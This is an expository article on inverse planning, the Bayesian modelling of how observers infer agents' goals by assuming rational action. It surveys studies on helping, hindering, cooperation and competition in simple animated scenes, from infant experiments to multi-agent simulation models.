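# Inferring goals by assuming rational action: how observers read cooperation and competition, and misread poor coordination

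## How an observer infers a goal from actions

Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goal from its actions. A planner starts with a goal and looks for efficient ways to reach it. An observer using inverse planning works backwards from the actions, asking which goal would have led a planner to choose them. Cognitive scientists use the idea to model how people understand one another. Computer scientists use a related method, inverse reinforcement learning, to infer the rewards an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. An observer watching several agents can use the same reasoning to judge how they relate to each other, for instance whether they are working together or competing for the same prize.

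The method depends on the rationality assumption, which is that agents tend to choose actions that serve their goals efficiently. Psychologists and philosophers held versions of this assumption long before anyone wrote it as an equation.

### Goals and efficient action

People readily explain movement by goals, even when the moving things are clearly not alive. In 1944, in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel asked viewers to describe a short silent film. Gottschall (2021) recounts in *Our storytelling nature* that it was a crude stop-motion animation of cardboard cut-outs. Two triangles and a small circle move around a rectangle with a side that opens and closes like a flap. Only one viewer described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others saw living beings, mostly people, and interpreted a collision between shapes as a fight.

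The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this habit into an explicit strategy, the intentional stance, and set out its steps in *True Believers* (1981). The predictor decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants. For example, a person playing against a chess computer can predict, without knowing anything about its circuits, that it will leave a knight alone because taking the knight would lose it a rook. Dennett advised starting from the assumption of perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances dictate. He gave no measure of how far to revise, and he set aside the hard cases of irrationality.

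Developmental psychologists looked for the earliest form of the assumption. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) showed infants a cartoon in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a block to reach a large circle. Once the infants were used to this, the experimenters removed the block and showed two test scenes, one in which the small circle still jumped and one in which it went straight across. Infants tend to look longer at what they did not expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen that movement repeatedly. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely explains that jumping was an inefficient way to reach the large circle once the block was gone. A control group had watched the same jumps with the block behind the small circle, where it was not in the way. Those infants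 looked equally long at both test scenes, so the jump was not simply more fun to watch.

From such results, Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, proposed that one-year-olds relate an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation through a "principle of rational action", the assumption that actions reach goals by the most efficient means available. Infants need no notion of beliefs or desires to apply this principle, so the theory assumes less than Dennett's. With it, they can infer any one of the three elements from the other two. It is less certain whether infants' understanding of agents begins with this principle, and Liu and Spelke (2017) treat the origins of the assumption as an open question.

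### Why the observer needs the assumption

Suppose a friend in the kitchen pours water from a bottle into a cup. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, list some of the goals that would fit: filling the cup, emptying the bottle, cooling the cup, measuring the water, or playing with something wet. Inferring the friend's goal is an inverse problem, meaning that the evidence alone does not determine the answer. The observer can solve it only by assuming something about how goals produce actions. Without such an assumption, any goal fits any behaviour. For example, a man walking away from a door may still want to go through it, if the observer does not assume that he pursues his goals sensibly.

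Csibra and Gergely compare goal inference with vision. Infinitely many arrangements of objects could cast the same image on the retina, and the visual system narrows them down partly by assuming that light comes from above. That assumption works well outdoors but can fail when a lamp on the floor lights objects from below. The efficiency assumption is also usually right, since animals tend to conserve energy, but it misleads an observer who has missed something about the situation. For example, if the observer doesn't know that a short corridor is locked, someone who takes the long one instead will seem to want something in it.

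The observer needs to know how the world works as well as what the agent did. A set of word problems in Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, illustrates this. Alice is on an obstacle course and picks up a red key. The bronze trophy is behind a red door, and the gold and silver trophies are behind a door of another colour. Alice is probably after bronze if keys open doors of their own colour, but gold or silver if keys open only doors of a different colour.

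### The calculation

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned all this into a calculation and tested it on people. They began with a standard model of planning, the Markov decision problem. Its parts are these:

- A **state** is everything about the present situation that bears on what can happen next, such as where the agent and the walls are.
- An **action** is a move available to the agent in that state.
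- A **reward** is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and a **cost** is a negative reward.
- A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.

In the experiments, the agent moved about a small grid. It received a penalty of 1 for a step up, down or sideways and √2 for a diagonal step. It also received a penalty of 1 for standing still, to give it a reason to keep going. The penalties stopped when it reached its goal.

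The planner's central quantity is the action value, or Q-value: the total future reward, minus costs, that the agent can expect from taking an action now and planning well afterwards. For a given goal,

Q(state, action) = immediate reward − immediate cost + expected value of the next state.

The value of the next state depends on the states that follow it. Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), gives the full derivation. Baker solves for all the values together by starting with a guess and updating every state's value until the values stop changing. The observer has to do this once for every goal under consideration, because the same step can be good for one goal and poor for another.

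A perfect planner would always take the action with the highest value. Baker and colleagues assumed something looser, the softmax choice rule, on which the probability of an action rises with its value:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β × Q(state, action)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions.

The rationality parameter β represents how reliably the observer expects the agent to pick the best action. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. Lowering β puts Dennett's "revise downward" in numerical terms.

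The last step is Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief on evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × Π P(action | state, goal)

P(goal) is the prior, how probable the observer thought the goal was before seeing any actions. The product (Π) of the softmax probabilities of all the observed actions is the likelihood, how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal. The left-hand side is the posterior, the observer's revised belief. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

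The prior matters more than it may seem to. Baker and colleagues point out that an infinite number of goals could explain any behaviour, and that an observer can fit any path as closely as they like by adding stops along the way. For example, a walker who swerves might have wanted to visit the exact spot where they swerved. If elaborate goals have a lower prior, the observer favours such an explanation only once there is enough evidence for it, for instance because the walker passes through the same spot from several starting points.

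### An illustration with two doors

In an invented example, an agent stands between door A and door B, and the observer thinks the agent is equally likely to want either. At each moment the agent can step towards A or B. A step towards the door it wants is worth 1 more than a step the other way, and β is 2.

An agent that wants A steps towards A with probability exp(2) ÷ (exp(2) + 1), or about 0.88, while an agent that wants B takes that same step with probability of about 0.12. If the observer starts with an even prior, seeing one step towards A therefore raises their probability that the agent wants A from 50% to about 88%. Each step towards A multiplies the odds on A by exp(2), about 7.4, and each step towards B divides them by the same factor.

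| Observed steps | Belief in A, β = 2 | Belief in A, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One towards A | 88% | 62% |
| Two towards A | 98% | 73% |
| One towards A, then one back | 50% | 50% |

β sets how much each action counts. An observer with β = 0.5 needs four steps towards A to become as confident as an observer with β = 2 is after one. At β = 0 no number of steps would move the belief at all, which is the "any goal fits any behaviour" problem in numerical form. The opposite extreme fails too. An observer who expected perfect choices would be certain of A after the first step, and would then have no explanation left when the agent stepped back, since neither goal allows both moves.

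The prior matters too. If the observer had begun by thinking B nine times as likely as A, one step towards A at β = 2 would have raised the probability of A to only 45%.

From these steps alone, an observer also cannot tell whether an agent cares a great deal and chooses erratically or cares mildly and chooses carefully. The formula only multiplies β by the value gap, so a gap of 4 with β = 0.5 gives the same 88% as a gap of 1 with β = 2.

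### How closely it matches human judgment

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments, with 16, 16 and 23 participants from MIT's subject pool. Participants watched a dot, which the instructions described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze. In the first experiment, the film paused partway and they rated how likely the alien was to be pursuing each of three marked goals. In the second, they saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, they saw one or more complete journeys and predicted its route from a new starting place.

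The researchers compared these ratings with three versions of inverse planning, which differed in the goals they allowed, and with a simple rule that the alien probably wants whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation of each with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model of the observer | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight | Predicted route |
|---|---|---|---|
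| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb does almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, so the 0.97 is less impressive than it seems. On most paths, the alien's latest step and its whole route point to the same goal. The most informative trials were those where they did not. In some mazes, a wall had a gap in it, and the direct way to goal B led through the gap. When the alien went around the wall instead, and its latest steps suited A and B equally, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They were taking into account that the alien had not used the gap. Inverse planning reproduces this judgment, unlike the rule of thumb.

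For the model that matched people best in each experiment, the best-fitting β was 2.0 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. So people do not seem to have one fixed expectation of how rational agents are. Baker and colleagues suggest that the second group may have expected noisier behaviour because the instructions said scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. β also depends on which goals the observer considers, and an observer who considers too few will underestimate how rational agents are. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best at 0.5 because it could account for detours only as noise, while the model with changeable goals could account for them as changes of goal and fitted best at 2.0.

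These experiments measure how closely the formula matches people's judgments about an agent, not whether those judgments are correct. A close match therefore doesn't show how badly observers misjudge agents that plan poorly. Baker's thesis cites evidence that people systematically overestimate how rational others are.

### Adding a second agent

A Markov decision problem has one decision-maker. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, extends it to several. The computer scientist Michael Littman brought stochastic games into reinforcement learning in 1994. A stochastic game consists of a set of agents, a set of states they share, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule, and a separate reward function for each agent. At every step all the agents act, and the next state depends on the combination of their actions. Their rewards may coincide, conflict or partly overlap.

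The value of an action now depends on what others do, so an agent has to choose based on what it expects of them, and the observer has to guess that expectation as well as the goal. Suppose, in the two-door case, that door A opens only for two people. A step towards A is worth 1 more than a step away if the partner is coming too, and worth the same if not. An agent that wants A and is sure of its partner steps towards A 88% of the time at β = 2. If it thinks the partner has only a one-in-four chance of coming, the expected gap shrinks to 0.25 and the figure drops to 62%. An agent that is sure of its partner but chooses less reliably, at β = 0.5, would also step towards A 62% of the time. The observer must also decide whether to count each agent's own costs or the pair's combined costs.

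People seem to take the wider situation into account when they judge two agents together. In another experiment in Baker's thesis, 20 participants watched two dots in a maze and said whether each was approaching or avoiding the other. In some layouts, people called a red dot's intentions unclear even though it moved directly towards a green one. According to the planning model, the gaps in the wall in at least one of these layouts made the move equally sensible for chasing and for fleeing. A rival model based only on whether the dots were getting closer gave the same answer wherever the walls were. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied inverse planning with several agents to two more social goals, helping and hindering.

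## Inferring that one agent is helping or hindering another

Some goals concern another agent instead of a place. A chaser wants to catch someone, and a helper wants someone else to succeed. An observer can infer such goals with the same calculation as before if they can write each goal as a reward. Chasing and fleeing are the easiest to write, because the reward depends only on how far apart the two agents are.

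### Chasing and fleeing

An agent that wants to escape doesn't always move away from its pursuer. If the only way out of a corner runs past the pursuer, the best move is towards them. In 2008, Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, in *Theory-based Social Goal Inference*, used this example to argue that the direction of movement alone is not enough to recognise fleeing. They defined two rewards:

Reward for approaching = −α × distance between the agents

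Reward for avoiding = α × distance between the agents

The distance is the length of the shortest route an agent could walk, so two agents on either side of a wall may be far apart. α sets how much distance matters to the agent compared with the effort of moving. Since an action's value includes future rewards, a fleeing agent will come closer for a few steps if that lets it get further away afterwards.

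The agent also has to predict where the other agent will go. Baker and colleagues built two versions of the model. In the first, each agent assumes the other moves at random. In the second, each agent works out the other's likely plan and takes it into account.

They compared both versions with people's judgments in the two-dot task described above, where people were sometimes unsure of a red dot's intentions when it moved towards a green one. When the red dot had an exit behind it, people were confident that it meant to approach, presumably because a fleeing dot would have left by the exit. The planning model predicted this difference, but its two versions made predictions too similar for the experiment to show whether observers expect agents to anticipate each other.

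### Helping as a reward for someone else's success

A chaser's reward depends on where the other agent is, while a helper's depends on what the other agent wants. Pushing someone towards a flower helps them if they want the flower, and hinders them if they want a tree on the other side of the maze. Ullman and colleagues therefore put one agent's reward inside the other's:

Social agent's reward = ρ × (other agent's expected reward) − cost of its own action

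If ρ is positive, the agent gains when the other does well, so it helps; if ρ is negative, it gains when the other does badly, so it hinders. The size of ρ is how much the agent cares about the other agent compared with its own costs. Any action can count as help if it raises the other agent's reward, including giving a push, clearing an obstacle or stepping aside.

The observer works through the formula in four steps:

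1. For each goal the other agent might have, solve its planning problem to predict what it will do.
2. Use those predictions to work out how each of the social agent's possible actions would change the other's expected reward.
3. Solve the social agent's own planning problem, once for helping and once for hindering.
4. Turn the resulting values into probabilities with the softmax rule, and compare them with what the agents did.

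In an invented example, a large agent can push a boulder out of a small agent's way or stand still. With the values Ullman and colleagues used, moving lowers the large agent's reward by 1, standing still lowers it by 0.1, and β is 2. The table shows how the large agent's probability of pushing depends on how much the push would raise the small agent's expected reward.

| Large agent | Push is worth 2 to the small agent | Push is worth 0.5 |
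|---|---|---|
| Helper who cares a lot (ρ = 3) | over 99% | 77% |
| Helper who cares a little (ρ = 1) | 90% | 31% |
| Hinderer (ρ = −1) | 0.3% | 6% |

A push favours the mild helper over the hinderer by about 300 to 1 if the boulder is a serious obstacle, but by only about 5 to 1 if the boulder hardly matters, because a mild helper would then usually save itself the effort. An observer who doesn't know how much the agent cares has to consider several values of ρ. Ullman and colleagues averaged over magnitudes from 1 to 9.

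Two agents could reason about each other's reasoning forever. In their experiment, Ullman and colleagues prevent this by having the large agent predict the small agent's plan, while the small agent doesn't think about the large agent's goals. The small agent treats the large agent's movements as random, with movements that take less effort being more likely. It therefore has no reason to wait for help or detour around an expected ambush.

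The observer usually doesn't know what the small agent wants either, and so has to infer both goals together:

P(large agent's goal | actions) ∝ Σ P(both agents' actions | both goals) × P(both goals)

The sum (Σ) runs over the small agent's possible goals. Suppose the small agent wants either a flower or a tree, and the large agent wants the flower, wants the tree, or wants to help or hinder the small agent, which makes eight combinations. If the small agent has been heading for the flower and the large agent pushes it toward the flower, "small wants the flower, large is helping" explains both agents' movements well, while "small wants the tree, large is helping" explains neither.

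### How well visual cues do instead

Observers might instead recognise help from simple features of the movement, such as two agents getting closer together. Ullman and colleagues tested this with 24 scenarios set in a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one, and in 12 scenarios it could also move a boulder. The small agent couldn't push anything, and about 40% of its moves failed.

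Twenty adults watched each scenario cut off at four points, which made 96 clips. After each clip, they chose one of the four goals for the large agent and rated their confidence. The researchers compared these judgments with inverse planning and with an alternative model that used ten visual cues, including the distances between the agents and the objects and how those distances were changing. They fitted the cue model's weights to the participants' own judgments, which gave it an advantage.

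| Judgments compared | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as opposed to hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Full-length films only | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The overall correlations are close because visual cues are good at identifying which object an agent wants. They are also as good as inverse planning at separating social goals from object goals, perhaps because an agent with a social goal often moves away from both objects. They are weaker at telling help from hindrance. In one scenario, the large agent walked over both objects, then stepped off and blocked the small agent's path. That step was strong evidence of hindering for both people and the inverse planning model. Eight frames later, the cue model still didn't clearly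 favor either helping or hindering.

The cue model also transferred badly. When Ullman and colleagues fitted it to the scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.42, and when they swapped the two sets it was 0.36. A boulder creates new ways to help, such as clearing a path, that can't be identified from the cues for a helpful push. However, the researchers also partly tuned the inverse planning model, by choosing the range of its reward settings to fit the judgments well.

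People's judgments sometimes differed from those of the inverse planning model partway through a film. In scenario 5, the small agent was already at the entrance to the room with the flower. The large agent came up from below, pushed it one step towards the flower, then went off to the tree. People saw the push as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not strong evidence, because the small agent was so close to its goal that a helper could have saved effort by staying put. This resembles the right-hand column of the boulder example. People may give an agent credit for a kind act even when it achieves little.

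Ullman and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Under their formula, an agent helps only if the other has some chance of getting a worthwhile reward, but people often help with goals they think are hopeless. For example, someone might spend an afternoon helping a friend search for a ring lost at sea. An observer using the formula would have to treat this help as a mistake or look for some other goal. The researchers suggest that a helper might also care about the other agent's value function, the future reward that agent can expect from its present position.

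### Whether infants recognise help

In the formula, the social agent knows what the other agent wants. Real helpers don't always know this, and someone who gives a friend the right present by accident has not shown much consideration. Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues (2013), in *The mentalistic basis of core social cognition*, tested whether 10-month-olds take the helper's knowledge into account.

The infants watched a puppet show in which a lion reached through an opening in a wall and took the same toy four times. Doors then blocked the openings. Two elephants took turns lifting a door for the lion. One always gave it access to the toy it had taken before, and the other to a different toy. Afterwards, an experimenter held out both elephants and recorded which one each infant touched first.

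The elephants did the same things in every version of the show. The versions differed in whether the lion had chosen between two toys, which would reveal a preference, and whether the elephants had been there to see it. Hamlin and colleagues calculated what an infant who reasoned by inverse planning would conclude. The calculation assumed that a helpful elephant tries to bring about whatever it thinks the lion wants.

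| Earlier part of the show | Predicted choice of the elephant that gave access to the familiar toy | Infants who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lion chose between two toys, elephants watched | about 75% | 24 of 30 |
| Lion chose between two toys, elephants were absent | 50% | 14 of 30 |
| Lion had only one toy to take, elephants watched | 50% | 14 of 30 |

The second row matters most because infants should have favoured the same elephant there too if they cared only about whether the lion got what it wanted, or assumed that everyone knew its preference. The results were 187 times more probable under the full model than under a model with that simpler assumption. This figure depends on the exact percentages the two models predict, and it fell to 5.8 when Hamlin and colleagues assumed only that more than half of the infants would prefer the helper.

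The infants may have been drawn to the helpful elephant or put off by the unhelpful one, and the experiment can't separate the two. A more basic doubt is whether infants prefer helpers at all. The idea comes largely from a 2007 experiment by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, in which one character pushed a struggling climber up a hill and another pushed it down. Most infants reached for the character that pushed it up. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* proposed that infants simply liked the character they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* with studies that set the bouncing against a social cue, the climber's gaze towards its goal, and argued that the gaze drives infants' preference.

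Researchers in 37 laboratories later repeated the hill experiment with 567 infants and reported the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Some infants saw the characters push an inanimate object instead of a climber. Among those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper, no better than chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or doesn't exist. They did not repeat the elephant experiment, so its result of 24 out of 30 still needs an explanation. But if infants don't reliably reach for helpers, their reaching is a poor test of whether they recognise help. The evidence that people use something like inverse planning to identify help is therefore much stronger for adults.

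### When both agents have social goals

Ullman and colleagues gave a social goal to only one of the two agents. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, allowed both to have one. They call their model an extended social MDP, after the Markov decision problem (or process) it builds on. Each agent has a physical goal, such as moving a log to a construction site, and may also have a social goal towards the other agent:

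Agent's reward = reward for its physical goal + social term − cost of its action

In the model, an agent at level 0 has no social goal. An agent at level 1 may have one, but assumes that the other agent has only a physical goal. An agent at level 2 assumes that the other may have a social goal too, so it can help someone who is trying to help somebody else. To predict what a level-2 agent will do, the observer has to solve the first agent's problem at level 0, then the other agent's problem at level 1.

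Tejwani and colleagues took five kinds of interaction from microsociology, the study of face-to-face encounters, and gave each a social term:

- In **cooperation**, the agent adds its estimate of the other's reward to its own.
- In **conflict**, it subtracts that estimate.
- In **competition**, it mostly responds in kind, adding the other's reward if the other is cooperative and subtracting it if the other is hostile.
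- In **coercion**, it responds in a similar way but counts its own physical goal twice.
- In **exchange**, it gives a small extra weight to the other's physical goal, enough to do a cheap favour if the other is willing to return it.

For example, one robot may want an axe that is near a second robot, while the second wants a log that is near the first. If both are willing to trade, each can bring the object near it to a meeting point. If either is unwilling, each does better to fetch the object it wants.

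The researchers tested the model on a small grid with two robots whose physical goals were the same or different. Each robot had one of the five social goals or none, making 72 scenarios. Twelve people watched a film of every scenario and rated how confident they were in each type of interaction. The table shows how often each observer's top choice was the interaction the researchers had programmed. The inverse planning model in the third row follows Ullman and colleagues.

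| Observer | Cooperation | Conflict | Competition | Coercion | Exchange | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Extended social MDP | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Inverse planning | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Visual cues | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Inverse planning does fairly well on cooperation and conflict, which correspond to the helping and hindering it was designed for. Its scores on the other three are low partly because it has no reward that represents them. The extended model had a further advantage because it generated the behaviour in the films, so its score of 0.73 is closer to a best case than to a forecast of how it would do with real people.

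Competition was the hardest type for people too, perhaps partly because of how the types are defined. An agent that "competes" with a cooperative partner gets the same reward as an agent that cooperates with one. If the partner is hostile, its reward is the same as in conflict. In each case the agent would behave the same way under either label, so an observer can't tell which one applies by watching.

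The extended model can also infer competition where there is none. In one scenario, people recognised that the robots were not interacting, while the model assigned competition a probability of about 60%. Tejwani and colleagues don't know how many levels of reasoning people use when they make these judgments.

### Two agents with one object

Helping and hindering are harder to tell apart when agents are in physical contact than when they move one square at a time on a grid, where agents don't have to exert much force. Two people gripping the same sofa might be carrying it together or fighting over it, and from a distance these can look alike.

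To study such cases, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *PHASE*, created 500 short films in the style of Heider and Simmel, using a physics simulator. Two agents of varying size and strength move among walls, coloured landmarks and up to two objects. Each agent can see only part of the scene. Its reward includes a social weight *w*, which is 1 for helping, −1 for hindering and 0 for neither:

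Reward = (1 − |*w*|) × reward for its own goal + *w* × reward for the other's goal − cost

An agent that helps or hinders has no other goal. The researchers label a pair friendly if either agent is helping, or if both have the same goal. In the second case, neither agent has to care whether the other succeeds.

Their observer model, SIMPLE, starts with rough guesses about the agents' goals, social weights and strengths. For each guess, it simulates how the agents would move and compares the result with the film. The closer the match, the more probable the guess. It then picks a stretch of film where the simulation went wrong, makes a new guess from that stretch and repeats. In the 2021 tests, SIMPLE identified 87% of goals and 88% of relationships. Two neural networks identified at most 49% of goals and 77% of relationships.

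*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared SIMPLE's answers with those of 200 people who watched 100 of the films. It distinguished two kinds of adversary. *Opposing* agents have contrary goals, for example when one wants to stop the other from reaching a landmark. *Competing* agents want the same object in different places, so each gets in the other's way as a side effect.

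Competing agents often hold the same object and pull it in different directions. SocialGNN, a neural network that learns from the positions, movements and contacts of the agents and objects, often misclassified this as cooperation because the two agents and the object moved together, as they would if the agents were carrying it to a shared destination. SocialGNN identified the relationship correctly in none of the competing films, while SIMPLE did so in 91% of them.

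A simulation helps here because the two explanations predict different motion. If both agents wanted the object at the same landmark, their combined forces would move it there. If they wanted it at different landmarks, it would move irregularly as they pulled against each other. The observer also needs to consider how strong the agents are, since an object may move slowly because two agents disagree or because both are weak. Ying and colleagues tested a version of inverse planning that used information about which things were touching or close together but didn't model forces. It was good at recognising when two agents were pursuing independent goals, but even in those simple films it identified only 35% of the goals.

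Recognising that two agents are adversaries is easier than working out why. In the competing films, SIMPLE identified 59% of the goals, compared with 76% for people, although with so few films the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 77%. It often classified competing goals as opposing or independent. In one film, a red agent and a green agent wanted a blue circle at different landmarks, and the green agent eventually stole it. SIMPLE correctly inferred the red agent's goal, but gave weight to the possibility that the green agent was trying to keep the circle away from the red agent's landmark rather than move it to its own.

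Inferring intentions is difficult partly because, once one agent is blocking another, the blocked agent's movements no longer reveal which landmark it was trying to reach. Ying and colleagues point out that the film before contact often does reveal this, so an observer who starts watching late is at a disadvantage.

SIMPLE's results also come from unusually favourable conditions. It interprets the films with the same planner and physics simulator that generated them, so its assumptions about how agents choose are correct. The agents also know each other's goals, so they never obstruct each other by misunderstanding what the other wants. Still, viewers rated the films 3.98 out of 5 for how humanlike they were, close to the 4.06 they gave films that Netanyahu and colleagues made with people controlling the agents.

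SIMPLE needs many simulations to judge a single film, and Ying and colleagues doubt that people do the same when they recognise an interaction at a glance. People may use both visual cues and inference about goals. For *Both visual and theory-of-mind computations explain unique variance in the social brain*, Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) scanned 25 people as they watched 10-second films of social interactions, then compared the brain activity with a visual graph network and an inverse planning model. Each model explained some activity that the other did not, both in regions associated with social perception and in regions associated with reasoning about other minds. An exploratory analysis suggested that the visual processing came before the inference about goals.

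## Reading cooperation as a shared plan and competition as a best response

Two people who meet at a narrow doorway may each want the other to get through and still both step forward or both hang back, because wanting a partner to succeed doesn't settle what to do. The models of helping described so far give an agent a reward that depends on someone else's success, then let it plan on its own. *Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) instead distinguishes cooperation from competition by how agents plan. In its model, cooperators work out what the pair should do and each do their part, while competitors work out what is best for themselves, given what the other will probably do. An observer can then ask which kind of planning better explains their moves.

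### A game without a "cooperate" move

Economists often study cooperation with a payoff table like this one, where Blue's score comes first:

| | Yellow cooperates | Yellow competes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue cooperates | 7, 7 | −1, 8 |
| Blue competes | 8, −1 | 4, 4 |

Blue and Yellow each score more by competing, whatever the other does. In game theory, this means that competing dominates cooperating. But they get 7 each if both cooperate and only 4 each if both compete, which makes the game a social dilemma.

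Nobody labels the options outside the laboratory, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used small grids, played like a simple video game. On each turn, both players choose at the same time whether to move their coloured circle to a neighbouring square or stay put. A player loses 1 point for trying to move and nothing for staying. Two circles can't share a square or swap places, and if both try to enter the same square, one of them, picked at random, gets in. A player who reaches a square of their own colour earns 10 points and ends the round for both, so both can score only by arriving on the same turn.

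In one layout, both players score if they go to goals at opposite sides. Heading for the middle takes fewer moves, but if both players do it, they collide and only one gets any reward. A step to the left might be generous in this grid and selfish in another, so the researchers needed a definition of cooperation that didn't mention particular moves.

### Cooperation as planning for the pair

They defined a cooperative action as one that is good for the group. Each player imagines a group agent, a single planner who controls both circles and whose reward combines the two players' scores:

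U(group) = *w* × U₁ + (1 − *w*) × U₂

The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much player 1's score counts compared with player 2's. At *w* = 0.5, the two scores count equally. Each player can simulate the group agent separately by looking at the game from outside instead of from their own position, so the group agent doesn't have to exist.

With one planner in charge, the stochastic game becomes an ordinary Markov decision problem in which each action is a pair of moves. Joint planning then has three steps:

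1. Find the value of every pair of moves: Q(state, a₁, a₂) = the expected value of [U(group) + 0.9 × the best Q available from the next state]. The 0.9 makes later rewards count a little less.
2. Turn the values into probabilities with the softmax rule: P(a₁, a₂ | state) ∝ exp(β × Q). The researchers set β to 4, so the group agent rarely picks a poor pair.
3. Add up the probabilities over everything the partner might do: P(a₁ | state) = Σ P(a₁, a₂ | state), where the sum runs over a₂.

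The third step is needed because a player can move only one circle. The resulting plan still includes an expectation about the partner, and it covers what both players should do from any later position, including after a collision.

This step can also lower the players' expected payoffs. In one of the grids, two plans are equally good: both players go clockwise, or both go anticlockwise. A group agent would pick one and carry it out. Two separate players each go clockwise half the time, so their directions match only half the time, and they can collide even though they share a goal and plan well. Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, calls the loss the "cost of autonomy". It is the payoff a player could expect if a group agent really controlled both circles, minus the payoff the player can expect when each carries out their own part. If matching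 were worth 8 points to each player and failing to match were worth 6, the cost of autonomy would be 1 point.

### Competition as a best response

Competitors try to maximise their own score. Unlike the hinderers in Ullman and colleagues' model, they don't want the other player to fail.

To choose well, a competitor has to predict the other player, who may be trying to predict the competitor. Level-k reasoning cuts this regress off at the bottom:

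- A **level-0** player ignores the other player and takes an efficient route to the goal, as if alone on the grid.
- A **level-1** player assumes that the other is at level 0, and chooses the best response.
- A **level-2** player assumes that the other is at level 1, and so on.

At each level, the player treats the other as a moving part of the environment:

P(next state | state, a₁) = Σ P(next state | state, a₁, a₂) × P(a₂ | other player at level k − 1)

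Once the player has this transition rule, it faces an ordinary single-player planning problem. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used level 1 and got similar results with higher levels. Behavioural economists commonly start from a level-0 player who acts at random, but on a grid it is easy to imagine a level-0 player who walks as if nobody else were there. Equilibrium models avoid the regress differently, by assuming that each player's choice is best given what the others actually do.

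Joint planners also avoid the regress. Both plan from the same outside view of the game, so neither has to guess what the other is guessing.

### What a move reveals depends on the game

A player, or someone watching, can now infer the mode of planning with Bayes' rule:

P(mode | moves) ∝ P(moves | mode) × P(mode)

The likelihoods come directly from the two planners. How much a move reveals depends on how differently the planners would act in that game.

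In an invented example that uses the payoff table above with β = 1 and equal weights, the pair's average score is 7 if both cooperate, 4 if both compete and 3.5 if they do different things. A joint planner therefore cooperates about 93% of the time. A competitor who expects the other player to compete cooperates less than 1% of the time, because cooperating would lower their score from 4 to −1. In the grid with two directions, neither kind of planner has a reason to prefer either direction.

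| What the player does | Probability if cooperating | Probability if competing | Belief in cooperation, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates in the dilemma | 93% | 0.7% | 99% |
| Competes in the dilemma | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Goes clockwise in the direction game | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Observers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same outcome, depending on the game. In a coordination game, the players' interests agree and they only need to match their choices, so if both reach their goals, they may just have been lucky. In a social dilemma, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out, only an intention to cooperate fits that outcome.

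A small change can make an uninformative game informative. Suppose the two players have chosen the same direction, but one falls a step behind. The player in front can now enter the goal and end the round, or wait. A competitor would enter, so waiting is strong evidence of cooperation.

Kleiman-Weiner tested whether people draw such conclusions by asking them to judge how cooperative two players were from a few moves. In a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, people saw both players as cooperative after each took just one step towards the outer goals. When Blue stepped towards the middle, people leaned slightly towards seeing Blue as competitive. They rated Blue as cooperative as Yellow if Blue then waited, but became surer that Blue was competing if Blue went straight for the goal. After a collision in the middle, people judged both players competitive, but they reversed their judgment of Blue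 if Blue waited just once.

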